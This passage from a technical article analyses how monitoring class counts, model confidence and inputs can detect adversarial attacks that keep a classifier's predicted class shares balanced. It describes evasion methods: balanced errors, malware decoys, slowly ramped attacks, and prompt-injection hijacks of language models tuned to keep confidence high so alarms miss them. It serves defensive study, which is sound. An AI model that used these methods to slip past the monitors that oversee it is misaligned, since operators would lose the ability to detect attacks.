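Here p̃ᵢ is the share of class i that the attack actually produces. For small differences, D is about half of Σ (p̃ᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ, which is the noncentrality per prediction in Pearson's test. Over n predictions the noncentrality is therefore about 2nD. With 12 classes the test has 11 degrees of freedom, and for a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power it needs a noncentrality of about 16.8. The number of predictions required is

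n ≈ 16.8 / (2D) = 8.4 / D

The next table applies this to 12 equally common classes. The second column gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in each share, and the last column is for an attacker who alters a random tenth of the stream.

| Divergence D | Typical error in a share | Predictions needed, all inputs altered | Predictions needed, 10% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7 points | 84 | 8,400 |
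| 0.01 | 1.2 points | 840 | 84,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.4 points | 8,400 | 840,000 |

If an attack covers the whole stream and its class shares are off by about one percentage point, monitoring can detect it in less than an hour at 1,000 predictions an hour. If it covers a tenth of the stream, detection takes 100 times as many predictions, or three and a half days.

For the random targets, Vadillo and colleagues report that at distortion limits of 0.05 and above, all the methods except "shares only" missed the intended shares by less than 9 percentage points in the worst class and by about 3 points on average. If a balanced attack on every input missed by an average of 3 points, Pearson's test would need at most about 130 predictions to detect it. With an average error of one point, it would need up to about 1,170. The normal class distribution is an easier target than most random ones, so a balanced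 attack should miss by less than 3 points on average.

Confirming that an attack keeps predicted classes very closely balanced takes a lot of data. In a test on 6,000 recordings, even a perfectly balanced attack would show a measured divergence of about 0.0009 by chance. A test of that size can't distinguish a perfectly balanced attack from one with a true divergence of a few ten-thousandths. An operator with a long record of predictions and very stable class shares could eventually detect a divergence that small.

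Few real streams are that stable, and the looser thresholds commonly used would miss larger leaks too. For small differences, the population stability index is about twice the divergence, so a divergence of 0.01 gives an index of about 0.02, one fifth of the level at which banks start to investigate. Increasing the window size would not trigger that rule. Google's sample threshold of 0.1 would also miss a worst-class error of 9 points, unless chance pushed the measured change above the threshold.

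Predicted class counts can also become unbalanced after the attack begins if the mix of true classes changes. Suppose the attack makes the classifier label each of ten equally common classes as the next one, and class 3 then grows from 10% to 15% of inputs. The monitor shows growth in class 4 instead. An alarm is no more likely than it would be without the attack, but it points to the wrong class. An operator who knows from another source that class 3 has grown could notice the mismatch without labelling any inputs. For example, a hospital might know from its admissions that more patients have a certain disease.

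### Attacks that shift the shares without an alarm

An attacker may want class shares that differ from the normal ones. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2023) extended the same work in its journal version, *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions*. They added a second task, classifying tweets by emotion, and tested the attacks against methods for detecting label shift. They report that their attacks could evade these methods.

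Vadillo, Santana and Lozano tested whether attacks could shift the class shares without triggering the detector, which is a different test from keeping the shares perfectly balanced. According to their study's code repository, *ACPD*, they drew 1,000 random target distributions, attacked the classifier to match each one, and ran the detector on increasingly large batches of predictions. Such an attack exploits the detector's tolerance, the range of changes it accepts as chance, which narrows as the batch grows. If the normal shares stay constant and the detector keeps pooling its data, an attack that moves the shares by a fixed amount will eventually cross the threshold. If the detector instead starts over after every 1,000 predictions, the tolerance never narrows, and a small shift can continue indefinitely with only an occasional alarm.

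### One perturbation for every input

The speech attacks select an alteration for each recording. A universal perturbation applies the same alteration to every input, so the attacker can't control individual predictions. The choice of perturbation also determines the transition matrix.

A balanced universal perturbation could exist. With ten classes, balance imposes nine independent conditions, while a perturbation for a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 adjustable numbers. But having more adjustable numbers than conditions doesn't guarantee a solution, especially if the perturbation must also stay small and fool the classifier often. Universal perturbations also tend to push most inputs into a dominant label, which works against balance. Vadillo and colleagues did not try to find a single perturbation that produces chosen class shares, but they name it as a goal for future research.

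Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, measured how much one universal perturbation lowers accuracy in each class. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the perturbation cut overall accuracy from 94.9% to 20.9%, and accuracy fell in every class except "bird". That would be expected if the perturbation pushed most images towards "bird", since bird photographs would still be classified correctly. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, many classes kept high accuracy.

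Larger accuracy losses in some classes than in others don't prove that the predicted class counts became uneven. In CIFAR-10, images from the other nine classes could in theory have been misclassified only as one another, which would leave the number of "bird" predictions unchanged. The study reports accuracy by true class but not which labels the misclassified images received, so it supports the case for imbalance only in combination with the direct evidence on dominant labels.

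When Benz and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each of ten classes, accuracy fell to around 10% or lower in every class. They note that an attacker couldn't use these perturbations in practice, because choosing the right one requires knowing each input's true class. An attacker who can run the classifier could instead use its prediction on the unaltered input, which is usually correct. But the attacker would then have to check every input before altering it, which removes the main convenience of a universal perturbation. The predicted classes might still be unbalanced, because the perturbations were designed to cause any kind of error, and several could push inputs toward the same wrong class.

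Dominance also protects the operator less well against a mixture of perturbations, because perturbations that favor different classes can cancel each other's errors in the total class counts. In the extreme case, the predicted class of an altered input is independent of the input and follows the normal class shares. Every row of T then equals p, so pT = p. With ten equally common classes, 90% of predictions would change, and the other 10% would land in their usual class by chance. Real perturbations succeed more often on some classes than on others, so an actual mixture would still shift the class counts, as the speech attacks did.

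### Backdoors that move every class

A backdoor attack can produce a fixed but balanced transition matrix more directly, because its hidden trigger can in principle cause any pattern of errors the classifier can learn. An attack whose trigger moves every class to a different one is called an all-to-all backdoor. The ten-class example, in which each class becomes the next, is the simplest case. When the classes are equally common and the trigger always works, the proof of invisibility applies in full.

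Both conditions matter. Suppose an attacker puts the trigger on every input, and its success rate alternates between 95% and 85% from one class to the next around the loop. Each class's share of predictions then rises or falls by one percentage point, and Pearson's test needs about 1,565 predictions to detect the attack. If only a tenth of the inputs carry the trigger, the test needs about 156,500.

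Attacks can shift the class shares much more when the classes are unequal. If a trigger moves every input in each class to another class, the shares stay the same only when all the classes in a loop are equally common. For example, suppose a trigger swaps two classes with shares of 95% and 5%. If a random tenth of inputs carry the trigger, the rarer class rises from 5% to 14% of predictions, and a test of that share alone would detect the change after about 46 predictions. An attacker who alters each input separately can revise the transition matrix when the class shares change, but a backdoor's pattern is fixed when training ends, so its attacker can restore balance only by controlling which inputs carry the trigger.

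## What if the attacker wants one particular kind of error?

A directed attack causes errors in only one direction, such as labeling malware as benign, so it changes the class counts. To keep the counts unchanged, the attacker must also cause an equal number of errors in the opposite direction, which don't help the attacker otherwise and may attract attention. Without these extra errors, the attacker can still escape detection by passing only a few files a day, or by starting so slowly that the monitor adapts.

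### The price of balance

Suppose a classifier checks 10,000 files a day and flags 2% of them, or 200, as malware. Assume for now that it is always right unless attacked. The daily count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14 files. If an attacker disguises 100 of the malicious files to pass as benign, the count falls from 200 to 100, a drop of about 7 standard deviations, which chance would practically never produce.

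To hide the drop, the attacker needs the classifier to flag 100 benign files as malware. These decoys, about 1% of the benign files, bring the count back to 200, so no test of class counts can detect the attack. Within the limit on balanced attacks, 2(1 − p_max), the attacker could even get all 200 malicious files passed and 200 benign ones flagged in their place.

Many monitors would miss the attack even without decoys, because their thresholds suit common classes better than rare ones. Halving the malware share gives a population stability index (PSI) of 0.007, far below the banks' lower threshold of 0.10. Even if malware disappeared from the predictions, no share would move by more than 0.02, which is not enough to cross Google's sample threshold.

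The calculation also assumes that the 100 files are part of the usual traffic and that the classifier would otherwise have flagged them. If an attacker instead sends 100 additional malicious files and all of them pass, the classifier still flags about 200 files, now out of 10,100. The malware share falls from 2% to 1.98%, about a seventh of a standard deviation, so the attacker has almost no shift to hide. Monitoring class counts can therefore detect when the classifier stops catching malware it used to catch, for example because the attackers behind a long-running campaign start disguising their files, but it reveals very little about new malware that the classifier never caught.

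### What decoys cost

With 100 decoys, half of the day's flagged files are harmless. An analyst who opened ten of the flagged files at random would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding only malware.

Decoys are less conspicuous in practice because real classifiers already raise false alarms. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes the underlying problem as the base-rate fallacy, in which even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms when real attacks are rare. If the classifier in the example wrongly flagged 1% of benign files, it would raise 98 false alarms a day alongside its 200 correct ones. The attack would then increase the false share of alarms from a third to two thirds. Analysts who check their alarms should notice that change, but some face far worse ratios. *The Exclusion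 Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were real attacks. Even at the low end of that range, a hundred decoys would be less than half a percent of the day's alerts.

Analysts also have to recognise a decoy as harmless. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that investigate security incidents, human analysts under time pressure typically dismiss 70–80% of false alarms correctly. If that holds for decoys, analysts would recognise 70 to 80 of the 100 and treat the rest as real malware.

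Investigating 100 decoys a day would take analysts 17 to 33 hours, based on the 10 to 20 minutes per serious alert reported in *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The paper's AI investigator takes less than four minutes and costs less than $0.10 per alert, so checking all 100 would cost less than $10. These figures are only a rough guide, because tracing an alert to its origin is a different task from judging a single file. But if automated investigation works as well on decoys, an operator can afford to check every one, and the attacker can no longer count on analysts being too busy.

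Decoys can also do lasting damage to the defence. When a hand-written detection rule raises too many false alarms, analysts often add an exclusion, which stops the rule from firing in certain circumstances. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to a large public collection of such rules. Maintainers had added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrawn them only 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. The operator of a trained classifier could respond to decoys in a similar way, by raising the probability at which it flags a file or by exempting some kinds of file. Either change would make it easier for real malware to get through, even after the decoys had stopped.

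The decoys may harm the attacker as well. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that a flagged input harms an attacker far more than an unflagged one, since it can get the attacker's account suspended. They suggest that a ratio of about 1,000 to one may be realistic where a flag is likely to close the account. At that ratio, the 100 decoys would do the attacker 1,000 times as much harm as the 100 files they hide. If the attacker can alter other people's files instead, the harm falls on those people. In lending, for example, the decoys might be creditworthy applicants who are refused, and some of them would complain.

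*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) measured how much attackers lose by disguising their activity in a related setting. The attackers copy a language model by sending it questions from many accounts and training a smaller model on the answers. When half the questions in each campaign were ordinary ones sent only as cover, the smaller model lost between 24% and 48% of the improvement it would otherwise have gained, because the cover questions taught it nothing.

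### Passing only a few files

An attacker who passes 10 malicious files a day without decoys lowers the count by 0.7 standard deviations. If the monitor treats each day separately and raises an alarm when the count falls by three standard deviations, the chance of an alarm on any given day is about 1%.

This attack isn't balanced, however, and the evidence accumulates. If the attacker passes m files a day for d days, the total shortfall is md files, while chance variation in the total is only 14√d. The shortfall in standard deviations is therefore

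(m / 14) × √d

and it reaches three when d = (42 / m)². At that point a monitor that pools all the days, with its threshold at three standard deviations, has an even chance of raising an alarm.

| Malicious files passed per day | Shortfall in one day (standard deviations) | Days until the shortfall reaches three | Files passed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 | 1 | 100 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 5 | 100 |
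| 10 | 0.7 | 18 | 180 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 71 | 355 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 1,764 | 1,764 |

An attacker who stays below three standard deviations for d days can pass at most 42√d files in total. That is about 230 files in a month but only about 800 in a year, or a little over two a day. Khilar derived the same square-root law for the number of useful questions an attacker can hide among ordinary ones, and concluded that a small but persistent difference only delays detection.

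The delay can be very long in practice. Khilar's monitors checked for groups of accounts sending unusually similar questions, and caught most campaigns when the attacker controlled a large share of the accounts. When that share was 2.5% or less, no monitor both caught the campaigns reliably and kept its false alarms near the intended rate.

### When the base rate moves

The table's figure of 18 days is correct only if the true share of malware is constant. Suppose it varies from day to day around 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, or 20 files. The typical daily variation then rises from 14 files to about 24, and an attack that passes 10 files a day takes 54 days to reach three standard deviations instead of 18. The 54-day figure is correct only if the daily variations are independent. A lasting natural decline from 2% to 1.9% would lower the count by 10 files a day, the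 same as the attack.

The share of software that is malicious is poorly known and can change a lot. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) collected estimates of the share for Android apps, which ranged from about 6% to 16% depending on the source and year. In the Windows files used in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026), malware made up 21% of the files up to September 2019 and 40% of those from November 2019. Some of that jump may come from how the files were collected, but the malware share in a live stream can also change when its sources change.

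The malware count can also fall because malware evolves. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that a classifier trained on old patterns may fail to recognise new ones. If new versions replace old ones that the classifier used to catch, the count drops as it does under a directed attack, even though nobody has targeted this classifier. The operator would want to know about the missed malware in either case.

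### Starting slowly

A gradual attack can evade a monitor that updates its reference. Suppose the operator compares each day's count with the average of the previous 30 days, and the attacker gets one malware file past the classifier on the first day, two on the second and so on, up to 100. After 30 days, each day's count is about 15 files below that average, which is only 1.1 standard deviations. By day 100, half of the malware is getting through. If the attacker then stays at 100 files a day, the difference disappears within a month.

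With a fixed reference from before the attack, the shortfall on day 100 would be 7 standard deviations. A monitor that pooled all the days since the start would reach 3 standard deviations on day 19. Unlike a balanced attack, a gradual one leaves plenty of evidence in the class counts, but the monitor has included that evidence in its baseline.

In Khilar's tests, when a campaign grew slowly through the weeks used to set the alarm threshold, one monitor's detection rate fell from 95% of weeks to 12%. In a later test on fresh data, the most robust monitor fell from 98% to 32%, and another from 89% to zero. But with a fixed reference, thresholds set once on early data raised false alarms in 12% of later weeks instead of the intended 1%. Khilar advises keeping a frozen copy of the reference alongside the updated one. An operator can then check whether the two are drifting apart, although natural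 change will also separate them.

A fixed reference doesn't guarantee quick detection either. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) gradually corrupted the sensor readings of simulated robots and monitored a model's errors in predicting the next reading. The corruption was almost never detected when it grew slowly, but was almost always detected once its growth rate passed a sharp threshold. Below that threshold, the errors stayed within normal variation for the whole trial, even though the reference came from before the corruption. More generally, *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) proves that many common detectors that compare two windows of data miss certain real changes, and that combining detectors can narrow these blind spots.

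### Malware that has to pass two tests

Two malware studies from 2026 tested what happens when an attacker has to get past both a classifier and a drift monitor. In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, Acharya and Zhang (2026) trained a neural network to distinguish malicious from benign Windows files. They then altered the numerical descriptions of malicious files, but not the files themselves, to make the network classify them as benign. They measured drift as the PSI between the network's malware probabilities for the original descriptions and for the altered ones.

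As the permitted alterations grew larger, the attack's success rate rose from 3.1% to 72.0%, and the average PSI rose from 0.103 to 0.511, about twice the level that banks treat as a material change. A variant designed to keep the altered descriptions close to the originals held the PSI to 0.090 but succeeded only 3.5% of the time. Even that 3.5% may overstate the effect of the alterations, because the network's accuracy was just over 95% and it probably misses some unaltered malware too.

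However, another variant, which tried to keep the altered malware as a group similar to ordinary malware, achieved more success with less drift. It succeeded 94.9% of the time with a PSI of 0.333, though this took alterations up to twice as large as the biggest in the standard attack. The PSI was still above the banks' upper threshold of 0.25, so none of these results combines a high success rate with low drift.

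Acharya and Zhang compared malware only with other malware, whereas a deployed monitor would also count benign files, which dilute the change. If 72% of the malware in the stream of 10,000 files passed as benign, the share of files classified as malware would fall from 2% to 0.56%. The PSI of the class shares would be only about 0.019, which a bank would ignore. But the number of files classified as malware would be 144 lower than expected, a drop of more than 10 standard deviations.

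Yang and colleagues studied detectors that judge files individually. A drift detector picks the 500 most unusual files from a month's supply, and analysts examine them by hand. For the Windows collection, this was about 8% of the files. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware as benign and the detector doesn't pick it. Balancing the class counts doesn't help the attacker evade such a detector, because it ranks each file by its own features.

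Larger alterations worked better against the classifier alone, raising success on Windows malware from 77.7% to 100%. With a drift detector called CADE added, success could fall as the alterations grew. CADE measures how far a file is from typical members of each class, and heavily altered malware resembled neither ordinary malware nor benign files. A second detector, Transcendent, judges a file partly by its distance from the boundary between the classes. Malware pushed far into the benign side can look like a typical benign file by that measure, so some large alterations that CADE caught got past Transcendent. A drift detector therefore helps most when it measures something other than what the classifier uses to decide.

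### When a rare class disappears

A rare class has little effect on overall accuracy, so a directed attack on it can show up in the class counts but not in the accuracy. In the malware example, getting 100 malware files labeled as benign lowers accuracy by one percentage point but halves the malware count.

Dahme (2025) gives a more extreme case in *Poisoned Acoustics*, using a classifier that identifies passing vehicles by their sound. About 84% of the recordings were of cars and 2.7% were of trucks. In this training-time attack, Dahme changed the labels of 48 truck recordings to "car" and left the recordings themselves alone. The resulting classifier labelled 95.7% of trucks as cars, yet its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as without the attack. Dahme points out that even misclassifying every example of a class can't lower accuracy by more than that class's share of the data, which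 is 2.7% for trucks.

Dahme didn't monitor class counts, but the attack's expected effect on them is easy to calculate. If the classifier normally labels 27 of every 1,000 vehicles as trucks, and the attack removes nearly all of those predictions, the count falls by about five standard deviations. To hide the drop, the attacker would have to make the classifier label about 26 other vehicles as trucks.

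The operator would notice the missing trucks only by comparing the classifier's output with a reference from before the attack. A reference window collected from the compromised classifier would contain almost no trucks, so the monitor would not flag their absence. The training labels would be a better reference, even though the attacker had tampered with them, because about three quarters of the truck labels were still correct.

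## Does watching the model's confidence expose a balanced attack?

A balanced attack keeps the share of predictions in each class the same but can still change how confident the classifier is. An operator who stores the class probabilities can check for that change with little extra work. The check works well against attackers who ignore confidence but fails against those who closely match normal confidence. Harmless changes in the inputs can also cause false alarms.

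### Three measures of confidence

The simplest measure is the maximum probability, which is the probability of the predicted class. The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities, so a small margin means that the classifier nearly chose a different class. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the classes:

H = −Σ fᵢ ln fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the probability the classifier gives to class i for one input. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class is equally likely. The table gives the three measures for a three-class classifier.

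| Soft outputs | Maximum probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.005, 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.06 |
| 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 0.55, 0.225, 0.225 | 0.55 | 0.325 | 1.00 |

The second and third predictions have the same maximum probability, but the third is more certain by margin and less certain by entropy.

For ordinary mistakes, the choice of measure makes little difference. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared them on 16 combinations of network and image collection. They used the AUROC (area under the ROC curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen mistake has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct prediction. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The maximum probability scored 0.876, the margin 0.874 and entropy 0.870. (They computed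 the margin from the network's raw scores instead of its probabilities.)

A monitor should compare confidence separately for each predicted class. Suppose half of a classifier's predictions are "cat", with an average maximum probability of 0.95, and half are "dog", with an average of 0.85. If an attack moves both averages to 0.90, the separate averages change but the overall average stays at 0.90. Separate averages also prevent some false alarms. If cats increase to 70% of the images, the overall average rises to 0.92, although the classifier is no more confident about either animal.

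### Just over the boundary or far beyond it

At a decision boundary, where a classifier's prediction changes from one class to another, the two classes have equal probability. An attack that stops as soon as the prediction changes therefore leaves only a small margin between the two probabilities. In the example where every class becomes the next one, each class would still receive 10% of predictions, but many of those predictions would have small margins.

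*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a study of statistical tests for adversarial examples, notes that such inputs often lie near decision boundaries. The balanced speech-command attacks are based on DeepFool, which looks for a small change that just crosses a boundary, so they probably lowered the classifier's confidence.

Other attacks keep going after the prediction has changed. Kalita and Singh tested projected gradient descent, a standard attack that increases the classifier's error over a fixed number of steps, on 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They limited the change to each pixel to 2/255 of the full range. Using low maximum probability to detect the attacked images gave an AUROC of 0.37, worse than guessing, because the attacked images tended to have higher confidence than the clean ones.

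*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) also reports an attack that left one measure of uncertainty lower than it was for the original images. A monitor that checks only for falling confidence would miss such attacks, so a monitor needs to check for rising confidence too.

### How many predictions a change in confidence takes to detect

Suppose an attacker alters 10% of inputs. The maximum probability averages 0.95 on clean inputs and 0.70 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. The average over the whole stream falls by 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. A one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power needs about

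n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 0.1 / 0.025)² ≈ 99

predictions, provided the operator knows the normal average precisely. The attack also makes the values more spread out, because it mixes two groups with different averages. Allowing for that raises the number to about 116.

By comparison, class counts would never reveal a perfectly balanced attack. In the running example, they need about 174 predictions to reveal an attack that forces 10% of inputs into a single class.

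The result depends heavily on how far the attack moves confidence. The next table again ignores the extra spread.

| Average confidence of attacked inputs | Predictions needed, 10% attacked | Predictions needed, 1% attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99 | 9,900 |
| 0.90 | 2,470 | 247,000 |
| 0.95 | no number is enough | no number is enough |
| 0.99 | 3,860 | 386,000 |

The last row requires a test for rising confidence. A two-sided test needs about 27% more predictions in every case. If the operator tests average confidence separately for each of ten predicted classes, with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per test, each class needs about 187 predictions to reach 80% power against the first attack.

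### Soft outputs compared with class counts

Rabanser and colleagues measured how much soft outputs add to class counts. They trained ResNet-18 on MNIST's digits and on CIFAR-10's photographs, and then changed the test images in several ways:

- They turned some images into adversarial examples with the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack that takes a single step.
- They removed images of one class, which produces label shift.
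- They added random noise, at three strengths.
- They rotated, moved and enlarged images, also at three strengths.
- They combined these geometric changes with a change in the mix of classes, in one case leaving only images of a single class.

Most of the changes affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. The researchers repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data, with samples of 10 to 10,000 images and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

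For class counts, they used Pearson's chi-squared test. For soft outputs, they ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each of the ten probabilities, each at a 0.5% significance level. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the tests detected the change.

| Images examined | Class counts, all changes | Soft outputs, all changes | Soft outputs, adversarial examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 19% | 13% |
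| 50 | 12% | 47% | 40% |
| 100 | 22% | 47% | 43% |
| 500 | 40% | 65% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 70% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 57% | 79% | 90% |

Soft outputs did better than class counts at every sample size, and they also did better than the other representations the researchers tried, including raw pixels. Testing the ten probabilities separately worked better than testing all ten together, which detected only 50% of changes with 1,000 images.

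Detection was harder when fewer images had changed. With 100 images, the soft-output tests detected 64% of the changes that affected every image but only 25% of those that affected a tenth of them. The worked example's estimate of 80% power after about 100 predictions is therefore optimistic for many real changes. It assumes a large drop in confidence and a single test designed to detect exactly that drop.

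The 90% figure for adversarial examples doesn't directly apply to balanced attacks, because Rabanser and colleagues didn't try to balance the errors or hide them from the tests, and they disclaimed any defence against worst-case attacks. Soft outputs also contain the information in the class counts. If an attack sends more images to "truck", the probability of "truck" is high more often, and the test for that class can detect this even if the classifier is as confident as before. A detection by the soft-output tests therefore doesn't always mean that confidence has changed.

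### Scoring inputs one at a time

An operator can also use confidence to judge each input separately. Balancing the class counts doesn't help an attacker evade this check, or the drift detectors that judge malware files individually.

*DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) monitors a speech recogniser's output distributions to detect attacks. At each moment of a recording, the recogniser assigns a probability to every possible letter or word fragment. DistriBlock calculates the entropy of each set of probabilities, its highest, lowest and median values, and how much it differs from the next set. It then reduces each measure to a single score for the recording. The simplest version learns the normal range of one score from ordinary recordings and flags any recording whose score falls well outside it.

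The researchers tested seven speech recognisers in four languages. When attackers forced a recogniser to output a chosen sentence, the simplest version of the detector separated attacked recordings from clean ones with an average AUROC of 0.99. The average was 0.97 for separating them from recordings with background noise. Average entropy did about as well as the best score.

Untargeted attacks, which cause any wrong transcription, were harder to detect. The AUROC was 0.87, 0.60 and 0.90 for three attacks. With thresholds chosen to catch at least half of these attacks, the average false-alarm rate was 49%. An ordinary classifier may be even harder to protect this way, because it produces only one set of probabilities per input, while a speech recognizer produces many per recording.

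Results for images also depend on the attack. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) slid a mask across each image and measured the entropy of the classifier's confidence. Attacked images often had a distinctive entropy pattern, but for four attack algorithms the pattern was much like that of clean images.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a balanced attack in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*. They asked language models to sort news articles into four topics, after planting text in each article to make the model choose a wrong topic drawn at random. The collection has equal numbers of articles on each topic, so successful attacks should leave the class counts roughly unchanged.

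Across fifteen planted texts, low confidence separated successful attacks from normal answers with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93. But when the researchers set an alarm to go off for about 5% of normal articles, it missed between 36% and 73% of the successful attacks made with a simple planted text on three large language models. The models were almost certain about most normal articles, so the cutoff below which the alarm went off had to be low to keep false alarms rare. In the first of two runs, the cutoff was a maximum probability of 0.62 to 0.72, depending on the model, so a wrong answer with a probability of 0.73 got through. Margin and entropy ranked the attacks about as well as the maximum probability did.

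Even if an alarm misses most individual attacks, an operator can still detect an attack on a stream by counting how often the alarm goes off. In these experiments, 27% to 64% of successful attacks set off the alarm, compared with 5% of normal articles. If successful attacks make up 10% of the stream, the overall alarm rate rises from 5% to between 7.2% and 10.9%. A one-sided test needs about 690 predictions to detect the smaller increase and about 110 to detect the larger one.

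For this to work, the operator has to know the normal alarm rate accurately, which is difficult with a small reference sample. For one of the models, Yao and colleagues repeatedly set the threshold from 100 normal articles drawn at random. In 95% of the draws, the share of attacks missed was between 24% and 64%.

### Attackers who match normal confidence

The proof that class counts cannot reveal a balanced attack also applies to confidence. Suppose a monitor divides each class's predictions into ten bands by maximum probability, giving 100 groups for ten classes. If an attack leaves the share of predictions in every group unchanged and the inputs are independent, no test of these groups can detect it. For example, the attacker could change one prediction from "cat" to "dog" and another from "dog" to "cat", keeping the probability of each at 0.97. Similarly, no test of the full soft outputs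 can detect an attack that preserves their distribution.

Matching all 100 groups is much harder than balancing ten classes because the attack has to meet 99 independent conditions instead of nine. Matching only the average confidence isn't enough, since a test of the whole distribution may still detect a difference. For example, if half of the attacked inputs have a confidence of 0.90 and half have nearly 1.00, their average can equal the normal 0.95 even though the distribution has changed.

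The second most likely class can also reveal an attack. A classifier that mislabels a cat as a truck may still rank "cat" second, whereas for real trucks the second class is usually "car". An attacker therefore has to match the probabilities of the other classes, not just the predicted one.

According to *AEGIS* (2026), early detectors assumed that attacks lower confidence, but adaptive attackers, who know the detector and adjust to it, can keep confidence high. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) showed that adaptive attackers can match the scores of benign images closely enough to evade detectors that rely on those scores.

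Yao and colleagues found that an attacker may not need to see the model's scores. When they changed the planted text so that it also raised the model's confidence, the alarm missed 95% to 100% of the successful attacks on the three large language models. Alarms based on margin or entropy missed 93% to 100%. The attacks set off the alarm no more often than normal articles did, so counting alarms wouldn't have revealed them.

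The match was still imperfect on the news articles, where the AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.78. An operator could use a rank test to check whether current confidence values tend to be lower than those in a large reference sample. If successful attacks made up 10% of the stream, the test would need about 660 to 2,300 predictions to detect them. On a second task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the AUROC was 0.51 on two of the three models, too close to 0.5 to distinguish from chance. If the true AUROC was 0.51, a rank test would need about half a million predictions.

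Matching normal confidence can make an attack easier to detect by other means. When Pizarro and colleagues adapted their attack to DistriBlock, the accuracy of the detector's simplest version fell to 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. But the attacked recordings became much noisier, and a second check, which filtered out noise and looked for changes in the transcription, raised accuracy above 92%.

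Kalita and Singh found a similar trade-off with images. They checked whether a prediction and its confidence survived six mild changes, such as a small rotation or a slight blur. This separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for maximum probability in the same experiment. An attacker could evade the check by making the wrong predictions more stable, but far fewer attacks then succeeded. The check also takes more compute, since it runs the classifier seven times per image instead of once.

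Some attack researchers now aim to keep the model's confidence normal. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) studies models that keep updating on the unlabelled inputs they receive. It measures stealth partly by how far an attack shifts the distribution of entropy.

### Harmless changes that also move confidence

A change in confidence isn't proof of an attack. Confidence depends partly on how far an input is from a decision boundary, so it can change without affecting accuracy if inputs move closer to the boundary or further from it without crossing it. A sharper camera might make a classifier more confident about images it already labelled correctly, and a run of foggy days might make it less confident without causing more errors.

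Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, measured how often such changes cause alarms. They studied networks that classify rows of data, such as medical or financial records, after pretraining on millions of artificial tables. They used 14 datasets in which the inputs had changed. The change was harmful in seven, meaning that it lowered accuracy by more than about 4.8 percentage points, and benign in the other seven. Each test examined batches of 128 inputs, with a threshold meant to give false alarms on 5% of unchanged batches. The table shows the average results for each group of seven.

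| Test | Alarms on harmful changes | Alarms on benign changes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 95% | 55% |
| Entropy | 96% | 58% |
| All soft outputs | 88% | 53% |

In one benign case, a set of income records, accuracy rose by 9.4 points, yet all three tests raised an alarm on every batch. Nguyen and colleagues' own monitor, which briefly retrains part of the network, was usually better at ignoring benign changes. However, they state that adversarial inputs are outside its scope.

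Rabanser and colleagues' tests also detected harmless changes. They detected a difference between photographs of the same objects taken from opposite sides, though the classifier was equally accurate on both. They even detected a difference between MNIST's official training and test images, which are supposed to come from the same source. Many of the most unusual test images were sixes, and the sixes in the training images leaned slightly further to the right.

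This natural variation limits what a confidence monitor can detect, as it does for class counts. In the earlier example, attacked inputs have an average confidence of 0.70. If the normal average varies from window to window with a standard deviation of 0.005, an attack on 10% of inputs takes about 131 predictions to detect instead of 99. The test never reaches 80% power against an attack on less than about 5% of inputs, however large the window.

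## Does watching the inputs expose a balanced attack?

An attack that lowers accuracy has to change the inputs, even if every class keeps its usual share of predictions. Monitoring the inputs can therefore reveal a balanced attack in principle, but the operator may need many altered inputs to detect it. Harmless changes in the data also cause alarms. Operators can compare a batch of inputs with a reference batch, search past queries for near-duplicates, or check each prediction by running a model on a changed or reduced version of the input.

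### Why the inputs have to differ

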